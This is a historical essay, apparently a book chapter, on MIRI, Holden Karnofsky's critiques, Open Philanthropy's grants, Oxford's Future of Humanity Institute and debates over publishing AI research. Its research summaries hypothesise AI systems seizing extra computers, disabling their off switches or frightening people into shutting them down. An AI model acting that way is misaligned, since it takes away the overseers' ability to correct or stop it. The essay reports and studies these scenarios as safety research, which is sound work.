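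Louie Helm, who joined the institute later that year as director of development, complained that Murray had known nothing about its finances and that the meeting should not have been called an interview with the institute. Karnofsky answered that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that Murray, Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had corrected the notes before publication. Helm thanked him and said he had not known this.

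### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

The staff had mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent several days in the San Francisco area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. He found nobody and became a donor. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his own mind. They spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The discussion continued by email until late June.

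Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) began with the question of whether research so far in advance could help. Tallinn thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that an AGI disaster would kill everyone. He compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, and thought almost any attempt was better than waiting. Amodei doubted the comparison because there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they imagined, in which case trying to defuse it could set it off.

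Karnofsky then described an AI that he thought would make the institute's research unnecessary. It would be similar to Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. Given a user's goal, the program would predict the outcome of each possible action and score it against that goal. It would then report the highest-scoring action and let the user examine the predictions or add conditions. It would have no desires and no function that could act on the world.

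Tallinn worried most about the part that made the predictions. Karnofsky had described it as a single calculation, but all the intelligence was in it, and Tallinn asked what would stop it from seizing more computers when it faced a very hard question. He also thought someone could easily turn the adviser into an agent by adding a loop that asked it for the best next step and carried out the answer. The loop might ask which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Competing groups would also be under pressure not to leave their machines idle while a human read the reports.

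Karnofsky agreed that a greedy or malicious owner could use the tool to develop weapons and take over the world. But he argued that such an owner would have no use for research on Friendliness, and that a well-meaning owner would have no reason to let the machine act alone. He also would not have trusted the research, because he did not think anyone could be confident enough that an AI would stay Friendly after rewriting itself beyond recognition.

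Karnofsky and Tallinn each thought the other's argument required too many assumptions to be true together. Karnofsky said the institute's work mattered only if AGI arrived suddenly and in one particular form, a program rewriting its own code. Tallinn replied that Karnofsky's scenario required the first AGI to be a tool, to have no side effects, and never to help anyone create another kind of AGI. Three independent conditions that each have a 90 per cent probability have only a 73 per cent probability of all being met. Tallinn put the probability of Karnofsky's scenario below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. Karnofsky said that Tallinn's summary was not exactly his position but captured his main intuitions. He thought it most likely that people using narrower AI systems would make the institute's work obsolete before AGI existed.

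### Karnofsky's critique of May 2012

A year later Karnofsky published a long post on LessWrong called "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute". He first argued against acting on a theory of Friendliness that nobody could test. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence, believed it had an airtight argument that the machine's goals were Friendly, and had asked a hundred of the world's best-qualified people to check it. If the institute then switched the machine on, he put the probability of disaster above 90 per cent, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure.

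Yudkowsky had a narrower role in mind for mathematical proof, which was to show that a self-improving AI would preserve its goals each time it rewrote itself. Such an AI might rewrite itself a very large number of times, and even a tiny independent chance of error in each rewrite would add up. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, a million rewrites would corrupt them with a probability of about 63 per cent. A proof could remove this danger, but it could not show that the programmers had chosen the right goals, and Karnofsky's objection also applied to that choice.

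His second objection was that the institute had neglected "tool AI", the Google Maps design he had described to Tallinn. Yudkowsky answered in June with a separate post. He objected to the suggestion that the institute had overlooked something obvious, since other researchers had not proposed it either, and the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed the risk without mentioning it. He also thought the comparison with Google Maps was misleading. A route planner only has to minimise something simple, such as travel time, but a plan to cure a disease could affect the world in countless ways. The machine would have to select which effects to show its user, and selecting them well would require a model of what people care about. Its builders would therefore face much of the problem that Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

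In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky said he did not believe that a sufficiently advanced tool was indistinguishable from an agent, and he did not completely rule out that tools might be safer. But he denied that calling a system a tool made it much easier to design correctly. A system administrator gave a more practical reason for doubt. When he wrote a program that answered a question reliably, he usually then let it act on its own answers so that he would have less to do. Karnofsky had expected people to keep answering and acting separate for safety, but the administrator's experience suggests that they will combine them as soon as the tool seems dependable.

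His third objection, which he had also put to Tallinn, was that the institute's work depended on a far more specific scenario than it seemed to. He then criticised the institute itself. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, which reproduces this part of the post, lists weak arguments, few impressive endorsements and a poor record of publication. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the institute, but Karnofsky had seen no statement from either that endorsed its specific views, and their talks made him think they disagreed with it. He was especially bothered that staff and supporters seemed to consider themselves unusually rational. He had enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's Sequences, but said they didn't prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that their writer could play. He feared that this belief in its own rationality let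 the institute blame other people's reasoning when its arguments failed to persuade them.

Karnofsky also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. Yudkowsky had named this kind of reasoning "Pascal's Mugging", after an imaginary stranger who demands money and promises a reward large enough to outweigh any doubt that he can deliver it. Karnofsky had debated the point in 2010 with the philosopher Nick Beckstead in the comments under GiveWell's post. Beckstead pointed out that a voter in an American swing state has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody considers voting an example of Pascal's Mugging. By the same reasoning, an effort with a one-in-ten-million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point might be worth funding.

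Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not trouble him if he had good reason to believe the numbers, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. He was troubled by vague claims whose probability he could not estimate at all. He did not feel he could say that the institute's chance of success was above any particular threshold, and he suspected that the human mind cannot assign a low enough probability to claims of this kind. Beckstead thought that one could often give a safe minimum for a probability without knowing the exact figure. The institute agreed with Karnofsky on this point. Its staff had told him in the 2011 interview that other people might use Pascal's Mugging to argue for the institute, but that the institute itself did not.

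### Theft, new managers and a new name

Luke Muehlhauser had been the institute's executive director for about six months when the critique appeared. He wrote that Karnofsky's objections were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect in ways the institute had not yet clearly explained in writing. When he took the job, he telephoned the institute's advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had no management experience, but found that he could solve nearly every problem by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had solved it before, and following their advice. Several of his reforms came straight from a beginner's guide to running non-profits.

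Yudkowsky suggested that the improvements had required more money than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, because many of them had cost almost nothing. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded, and that donations had kept it going until it found Muehlhauser. Another contributor recalled that the points system for visiting fellows rewarded papers, popularity on LessWrong and even housework, but gave nothing for improving the organisation. Someone who had worked with several charities said that they often take years to learn such things, and that the institute had been quite normal.

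The most serious failure was a theft by a former contractor in 2009. Karnofsky put the sum stolen at 118,803 dollars, about 22 per cent of that year's budget of 541,080 dollars. It was about 19 per cent of the 631,794 dollars in gross receipts that Willey later reported for 2009. Karnofsky blamed bad hiring or weak controls, and complained that the institute had never published a satisfactory explanation. Muehlhauser credited Willey, whom the institute had hired in December 2009, with consolidating its bank accounts and having three or four people check them regularly. A reader inferred from one of Muehlhauser's updates that the criminal case had not worked out.

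In its 2011 strategic plan, the institute set out to advance research on Friendly AI, build a wider community of supporters and improve the organisation. Karnofsky welcomed the plan and the monthly updates that followed, but found few goals by which to judge success. He thought "design a new website" was too basic and "publish more papers" too vague. He also asked why an institute devoted to Friendly AI spent so much time on LessWrong, rationality training and Yudkowsky's popular books.

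Over the next two years the institute gave up much of this other work. CFAR took over the training in 2012. At the end of that year Singularity University, an education company that Kurzweil had co-founded, bought the Singularity Summit, although the conference had been slightly profitable. Vassar had also left the presidency. In January 2013 the institute took the name MIRI, which reflected its intention to concentrate on technical research. It also began holding workshops for mathematicians. In 2015 Muehlhauser left to work for GiveWell, and Nate Soares, who had joined MIRI as a researcher the previous year, succeeded him.

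### The research agenda of 2014

In December 2014, Soares and his colleague Benya Fallenstein published a technical agenda that MIRI later called "agent foundations". They chose problems that they thought nobody yet knew how to solve, even with unlimited computing power. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon had explained how a machine with enough computing power could play perfect chess, long before anyone could build a strong chess computer. Nobody could yet explain in a similar way how to build a powerful AI that would reliably pursue the goals its designers intended.

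One group of problems concerned how an agent should reason. Theorists often imagine an agent outside the world, receiving observations and sending back actions. Such an agent cannot represent the fact that dropping an anvil on its own computer would destroy it, so MIRI wanted a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent of this kind also needs a decision theory, which must specify what would happen if a program did something that its own code rules out. The research on decision theory continued the work on Newcomb's problem that had formed the background to Roko's post.

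Logical uncertainty is a separate problem. A person who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi may reasonably give it a one-in-ten chance of being a 7, although the digit is already fixed. Standard probability theory does not explain this, because it assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Real agents have limited time to think, so they need a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about how other programs will behave.

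The problem most closely connected with Yudkowsky's argument about rewrites was how an AI could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it might try to rely on the principle that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. But a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent mathematical system cannot prove, as a general principle, that everything it proves is true. The AI could trust a successor that reasoned in a weaker system, but then each generation would have a weaker system than the one before.

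The agenda also covered mistakes in the goals themselves. MIRI used the word "corrigible" for an AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Suppose an AI expects 100 points from finishing its task. It has a reason to disable its off switch if being switched off is worth nothing to it, and a reason to press the switch itself, or frighten someone into pressing it, if being switched off is worth 200. Its makers could set the two values equal, but then it would have no reason to keep the switch working. Researchers working on this problem took Karnofsky's first objection seriously, because they assumed that the designers would get something wrong.

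A related problem was how an AI could learn people's values from examples without inferring the wrong ones, and how it could preserve the meaning of a goal when its model of the world changed. For example, an AI meant to make diamonds might have a goal that referred to carbon atoms, and then discover a better theory of physics in which atoms were not basic objects.

These are real gaps in theory, and researchers can study them without building anything dangerous. It was less clear whether closing them would help control the AI systems companies were building, which learned from large amounts of data and did not reason by formal proof.

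### Karnofsky changes his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. In May he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of AI a major priority that year. On 6 September he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a short account of how his opinions had changed, supported by a longer document.

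The longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains that in 2012 he had relied heavily on the assumption that every important subject had a community of qualified people, and that if they ignored MIRI, they probably had a strong argument against it. He had guessed that the argument was his own distinction between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have any concrete reason to dismiss the danger.

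The reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving an AI the right values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

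Progress in AI had also weakened his case for tools. He now thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had also expected people to be able to understand how an advanced AI reached its answers, but deep learning produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect.

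Karnofsky had therefore come to share much of MIRI's concern about AI, but he attributed this only partly to MIRI. He said it had improved its operations and answered some of his complaints, particularly about its lack of focus, but this was one of several lesser reasons. AI researchers' reaction to Bostrom's book mattered more. Multifoliaterose had argued in 2010 that the messenger could discredit the message, and Karnofsky's experience partly supports this. However, Bostrom had a post at Oxford and wrote more carefully, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from his reputation.

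### Open Philanthropy's grant and its reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI for general support. It had asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review some of MIRI's recent papers, and it published their overall judgement, which was mostly unfavourable. The reviewers judged that the work, taken together, was about what they might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years, though some rated it more highly than others.

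Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had made limited progress on the agent foundations agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might support. MIRI's staff disagreed with Open Philanthropy about the importance of the problems. The agenda's potential was harder to judge than its progress, because mathematicians could check whether a proof was correct and original, but nobody could yet test whether it would make a future AI safer.

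Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because it valued MIRI's early attention to a neglected problem, wanted people to try different approaches, and thought it might be underestimating the research. These reasons were consistent with Karnofsky's new willingness to support ideas that lacked expert approval, but they fell well short of the evidence of competence he had asked for in 2012. Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until the previous year, now worked for Open Philanthropy, but the published review was still harsh.

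That September, shortly after the review, MIRI released a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method sets prices in an imaginary market where traders bet on the statements, so that no trader using a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed the paper very favourably.

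## The Future of Humanity Institute: research on disclosure and conflict with Oxford, 2005–2024

Open Philanthropy also became the most important funder of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. FHI started with a small part of the more than £70 million that the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave the university in 2005, at the time the largest gift in Oxford's history. That small part paid for a few researchers for three years. The history of the institute given here comes mainly from its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg worked there almost from the beginning, and he says his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

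### How the institute chose its questions

In 2006 Bostrom described the institute's research agenda as "opportunistic". He wanted to study questions that researchers could analyse and whose answers would most help humanity navigate its future. In practice, staff looked for a neglected subject, showed that progress was possible, attracted other people to it and then moved on.

The Future of Humanity Institute's first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of improving human mental abilities. By about 2010 the philosophers who debated human enhancement had mostly settled into fixed positions, and FHI's staff thought that AI and global catastrophes mattered more. In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, who sometimes took on less relevant work to bring in money. A member of the institute complained on LessWrong that they had to "chase academic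 funding pots", and worried that private donors would then see the scattered results as a reason not to give.

FHI moved into AI research partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence*. In 2011 and 2012, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety. Many AI researchers doubted that the subject had any real science in it, so FHI's staff began presenting papers at AI conferences.

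A technical solution would be of little use if developers did not adopt it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled a winner-takes-all race and found that competitors may choose speed over caution. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start a programme on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage the technology. It became the institute's largest team.

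Bostrom tried to protect his staff from ordinary academic life. They did not have to teach, held few planning meetings and cared little about credentials. He hired people on contracts of two or three years, because dismissing someone at Oxford was otherwise nearly impossible. Sandberg estimates that about 30 per cent were offered an extension. The short contracts let FHI risk hiring unusual people, but they must have been uncomfortable for those who wanted a career there. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, with desks in every available space.

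Bostrom, the institute's director, was hard to find. Tanya Singh, who was sometimes his executive assistant, told the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years.

### Bostrom on openness in AI development

FHI published widely, while MIRI was moving towards keeping most of its results private. Two FHI papers are about how open AI researchers should be. In the first, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in a journal in 2017, Bostrom goes beyond his general typology of information hazards to ask how openness would affect AI development. He mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely, but he points out that a laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others. For instance, it could publish its safety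 methods and keep its code secret. At the most open extreme, it could put cameras and microphones in its offices and let outsiders listen to its meetings.

Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness would be good in the short run. More people could use existing techniques at little cost, although the gain would be small because so much was already public.

Over a period long enough for new research, openness also changes the incentives to do it. A company that cannot keep its ideas to itself may be unable to profit from them, and so may spend less on research. On the other hand, researchers duplicate less work, and a company that lets its staff publish can hire better people. Bostrom was unsure whether a general rule requiring openness would speed up progress, but he thought a single laboratory choosing to be more open probably would, especially if it worked on basic theory. He expected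 faster progress over this period to be beneficial, largely because past technological progress had been.

The long run is different because of what he calls the control problem, how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. If everyone has the same algorithms, laboratories differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the leader finishes its AI but needs another six months to build and test the controls. It can wait if its nearest rival is two years behind, but if several rivals are a month behind, waiting means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone who will not bother with controls. With rivals that close, the leader would also lose its lead by using a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

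The number of rivals matters as well as their distance. If each rival independently had a hypothetical 10 per cent chance of going ahead without adequate controls, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19 per cent with two rivals and about 88 per cent with 20, even though no individual rival would be more reckless.

The usual argument for openness is that it stops a small group from controlling the future. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, who thought the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but worried about a world with many independent powers and no way to coordinate them. If some future weapon is cheap to build and very hard to defend against, one of those powers will probably use it eventually. He also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check, because laboratories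 that share code may all build in the same flaw, and because competition among humans did not help the other hominid species.

One clear safety advantage of openness is that outsiders can look for mistakes. Bostrom thought developers could deceive themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get less feedback about safety. Outsiders might therefore help more with safety than with improving the system's abilities. He favoured openness about safety methods, goals and project governance. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which helps society prepare but may encourage a race.

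He considered a compromise in which a laboratory would share its code and scientific results at first and stop when AI became dangerous. Ideas published early would probably have spread by then. But a promise to share does little to reassure anyone who fears a monopoly if the laboratory can withdraw it at the critical moment.

An early version of Bostrom's paper was already part of a wider argument by August 2016, when Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness. She thought many were justifiably afraid that a few people would gain the power to build AGI and choose its values. Bostrom called his analysis tentative, and his conclusion depends on how one weighs that fear against the danger of a close race and on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a stronger reason to want AI soon, since almost 1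 per cent of them die each year.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on offence and defence

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generates text, and held back the larger versions in case people used them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released them in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly give its maker time to fix it before telling the public.

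OpenAI's critics also drew on practices from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a program that writes fake news, and published it to help others prepare defences.

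Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison was sound. Their model compares how much publishing a piece of knowledge would help people who want to do harm with how much it would help those trying to stop them.

Publishing an idea does little for an attacker who would have discovered it anyway or who cannot use it even after reading about it. Publication therefore helps attackers most in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who benefits also depends on what is published. A new scientific idea is most useful to very capable groups that came close to finding it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one.

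Defenders also gain little from what they would have learned anyway. Otherwise, their gain depends on how many people will work on a remedy, whether one exists, and how hard it is to put in place. These factors vary widely between fields, as some of the paper's examples show.

| Knowledge | Is there a remedy? | How hard is it to put in place? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, often within weeks | Easy, through automatic updates or a change to a website |
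| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, published in 2003 | No simple one, short of giving up master keys | Hard, because someone has to change the locks in each building |
| How to enrich uranium, in the 1960s | No adequate defence against the bomb | Bunkers give slight protection, but knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build them |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Only partial ones, such as screening calls | Hard, because people rely on voices to recognise each other |

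The last example comes from a real fraud, in which criminals imitated a chief executive on the telephone. It is harder to stop people from trusting a familiar voice than to correct a line of code. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI often exploits ordinary social habits like this one, because it automates things that only people used to do. Warning the public is a weak remedy and may make people distrust what is true.

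Software that detects AI-generated material might help, and a program that writes fake news, such as Grover, can also be good at recognising it. But attackers can also use the detector. When Grover's makers removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many new examples. The defenders are also often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably have discovered a published idea themselves. Attackers may therefore learn more from publication than defenders do.

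Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result. The paper rejects this excuse and recommends that they ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise everyone could publish and blame everyone else. The advice is less persuasive for a laboratory whose competitors ignore it, because withholding its results would mean losing the benefits of publishing while preventing very little harm.

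Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They had no measurements of how often this happened. They also left out the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing. Their main model covers deliberate misuse, whereas MIRI worried more about developers who would build something dangerous by mistake. A short appendix extends the model to careless users and adds a possible remedy, delaying publication until someone has fixed the technology itself.

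### The freeze and the leaked letter

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but it grew larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff had a joke unit of administrative work, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they once had to read and write to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. FHI never spent a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to hire and the freeze that followed.

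In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Every former member Ough interviewed believed the restrictions were meant to stifle the institute's work. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, had an offer of philanthropic money to extend it worldwide, but he could not go ahead because accepting the grant through the university was too difficult. The AI governance team left in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

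The faculty had complaints of its own. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. These were small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator who had helped to run FHI, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the deeper difference was that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world.

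FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff said this annoyed the university. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies of the institute. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it set the institute back administratively by about a year. Cotton-Barratt told Ough that he had hoped it would help FHI improve.

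### The 1996 email

In January 2023, an email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list as a student in 1996 caused more public damage. In it he praised blunt speech. As an example, he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and said he thought this was true. He also used a racial slur while describing how others would hear the remark. When he learned that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, he published the email himself with an apology. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it completely and said he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it.

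Some critics thought Bostrom's apology made things worse, because he left it to experts to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. The university condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. According to an extract Bostrom later published, it concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

Bostrom had written the email to a fairly small mailing list whose subscribers enjoyed provocative arguments. By 2023 he directed a well-known institute, and anyone could read the message without knowing the group. He could not control who kept a copy, and a promise of discretion among the original members would not bind later readers. This was an embarrassment hazard in Bostrom's terms, but the public also had a legitimate interest in what the head of such an institute had written. Publishing the email first let him attach an apology,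 but it also drew the attention of many people who would never have searched the archive.

### The closure

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and on 16 April 2024 the institute closed. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The university told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that it had taken a "difficult decision". Ough sent the university detailed questions, and it replied with the statement it had already released, which he found vague. Chris Timpson, who had become chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment.

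Most of the detailed testimony therefore comes from FHI's side, and it includes a good deal of self-criticism. Sandberg admits that the institute did not invest enough in university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Even if the faculty was as slow and obstructive as FHI's staff say, FHI may also have handled its relationship with the university carelessly.

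Cherwell also mentioned the email and the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, for fraud. The freeze began more than two years before these events, so they cannot explain it. They could have made the faculty less willing to keep the institute in 2023, but the university has not said so, and Sandberg's account of the final years mentions neither. FHI's short contracts, which had let Bostrom part with researchers who did not suit the institute, also meant that the faculty could close it by letting the contracts expire.

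## MIRI's decision to keep its research private, 2016–2024

While FHI researchers were writing papers about when to publish, MIRI decided to publish much less. Its staff already checked their ideas for danger. According to Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a MIRI board member, they "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was safe before releasing it in 2016. The paper showed that a reasoner could in principle give sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, but engineers who build AI systems have no practical use for the method.

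*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) quoted Salamon's remark. She added that MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, which she considered an even more extreme example. She mentioned the checks only in passing, without saying who did them or what they were looking for. But people who worried about releasing work this abstract would probably worry about releasing almost anything they discovered.

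A donor who followed the institute's work for many years recalled that in 2010 it decided not to publish an idea because it feared the consequences. As far as the donor knew, the institute had never released the idea, and people there might have forgotten it.

By the end of 2017, MIRI had come to value secrecy in other organisations too. In that year's fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) wrote that a project capable of building AGI safely would need a lead over its competitors, trustworthy leaders, good security and "research closure", which presumably meant keeping its results to itself. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions.

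### Deconfusion

Salamon said that most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as "inane" if she did not have the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's word for research meant to let people think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares explained it with his own childhood confusion about infinity. If eight plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 would have been just as confused. Soares was a worse mathematician than they were, but by the age of 20 he was no longer confused, because he had learned the clearer concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out later.

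Soares thought that people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, were still in the position of the mathematicians of 1700. For example, he could not say precisely what it means to reason about the real world, as a dangerous AI would. Nobody expects a program that plays Go to take over the world, because it reasons only about a Go board. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world, even though he is wrong about much of it. A precise definition would have to explain why his thoughts count as reasoning about the real world and the program's model of a board does not.

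In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research, based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a neural network to reduce its errors. The resulting systems can be very capable, but people find it hard to see how they work. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would let people follow a system's reasoning from the beginning. It hired programmers to test its ideas in software, much of it written in Haskell, a language closely linked to mathematical logic. The agent foundations research of 2014 also continued.

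Soares was excited about the new work but did not claim it was close to a usable result. He called it "blue sky" research and guessed that most outsiders would consider it of academic interest only. MIRI had warned its donors in 2017 that most of what it tried would not work.

### The policy of November 2018

On 22 November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Several staff members had helped write the announcement.

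MIRI gave five reasons for keeping its research private. It was in a hurry, because it thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe and did not know how much time was left. Its ideas were still too muddled to be much use to outsiders. Its researchers would progress faster if they could concentrate without having to explain their work or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Their insights might help someone build more powerful AI. Finally, they thought more freely when they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish, even if their fears turned out to be unfounded.

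To explain why outsiders would lose little, Soares pointed to the physicist Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Most scientists could safely ignore Faraday's notes and wait for Maxwell's equations, and Soares thought the same was true of MIRI's notes. He was also tired of meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose.

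Only one of these reasons, the fear of helping to build more powerful AI, concerns an information hazard, and it also explains why researchers felt inhibited. Soares compared MIRI to a start-up that works in "stealth mode" to avoid distraction. Someone who thought the fear absurd could still have supported the policy as a way to get more work done.

Two of the reasons also seem to conflict, because an idea that is useless to outsiders can hardly be dangerous in their hands. Soares could answer that it is useless now but might become dangerous after others have spent ten years developing it. That is consistent, but other safety researchers could presumably use those ten years to develop the idea into safer AI, so the question is whether they would benefit more from it than people building more powerful AI.

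### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two comparisons to explain what MIRI's discoveries might do if other people had them. The first was interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If a surveyor knows only that the area of a square plot is between 9 and 16 square metres, he can use interval arithmetic to work out that each side is between 3 and 4 metres long. A computer can use the same method to check that rounding errors in a long calculation have not grown larger than its user assumed.

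Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so sharing it poses no risk. If MIRI's insights were like this, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI should share them as widely as possible so that the people building AI would adopt them.

His other comparison was with probability theory. Probability theory alone is not enough to build a program that recognises cats in photographs, and an engineer can build one without thinking much about probability. But the researchers who developed machine learning relied heavily on probability and statistics, and their successors still use these ideas to understand their algorithms. An 18th-century mathematician could not have foreseen any of this. If MIRI discovered something equally fundamental about how minds pursue goals, it might help everyone building AI, including those who took no precautions.

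Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which of the two a given result would resemble. Deconfusion is meant to make new thoughts possible, and nobody can list those thoughts before someone has had them. He concluded that MIRI should be conservative and delay publication, possibly for a very long time. This is a reasonable way to treat an uncertain risk, since MIRI could publish a result later but could never make a published result secret again. Waiting also has drawbacks, some of which Soares listed himself. The later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it before AGI arrived, and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

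Soares's argument depends on how soon AGI will come. If companies were about to build it with existing methods, MIRI's ideas would have no time to influence them, and publishing would carry little danger. Many people at MIRI thought this at least plausible. But they disagreed, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

### The evidence from closed retreats

MIRI had some evidence that secrecy helped its researchers think. Soares wrote that he and others had noticed themselves flinching away from new ideas if they hadn't yet considered whether the ideas might help someone build more powerful AI. They usually hadn't considered this because it took a lot of effort. He feared they were avoiding a large area of research that might include most of the insights they needed.

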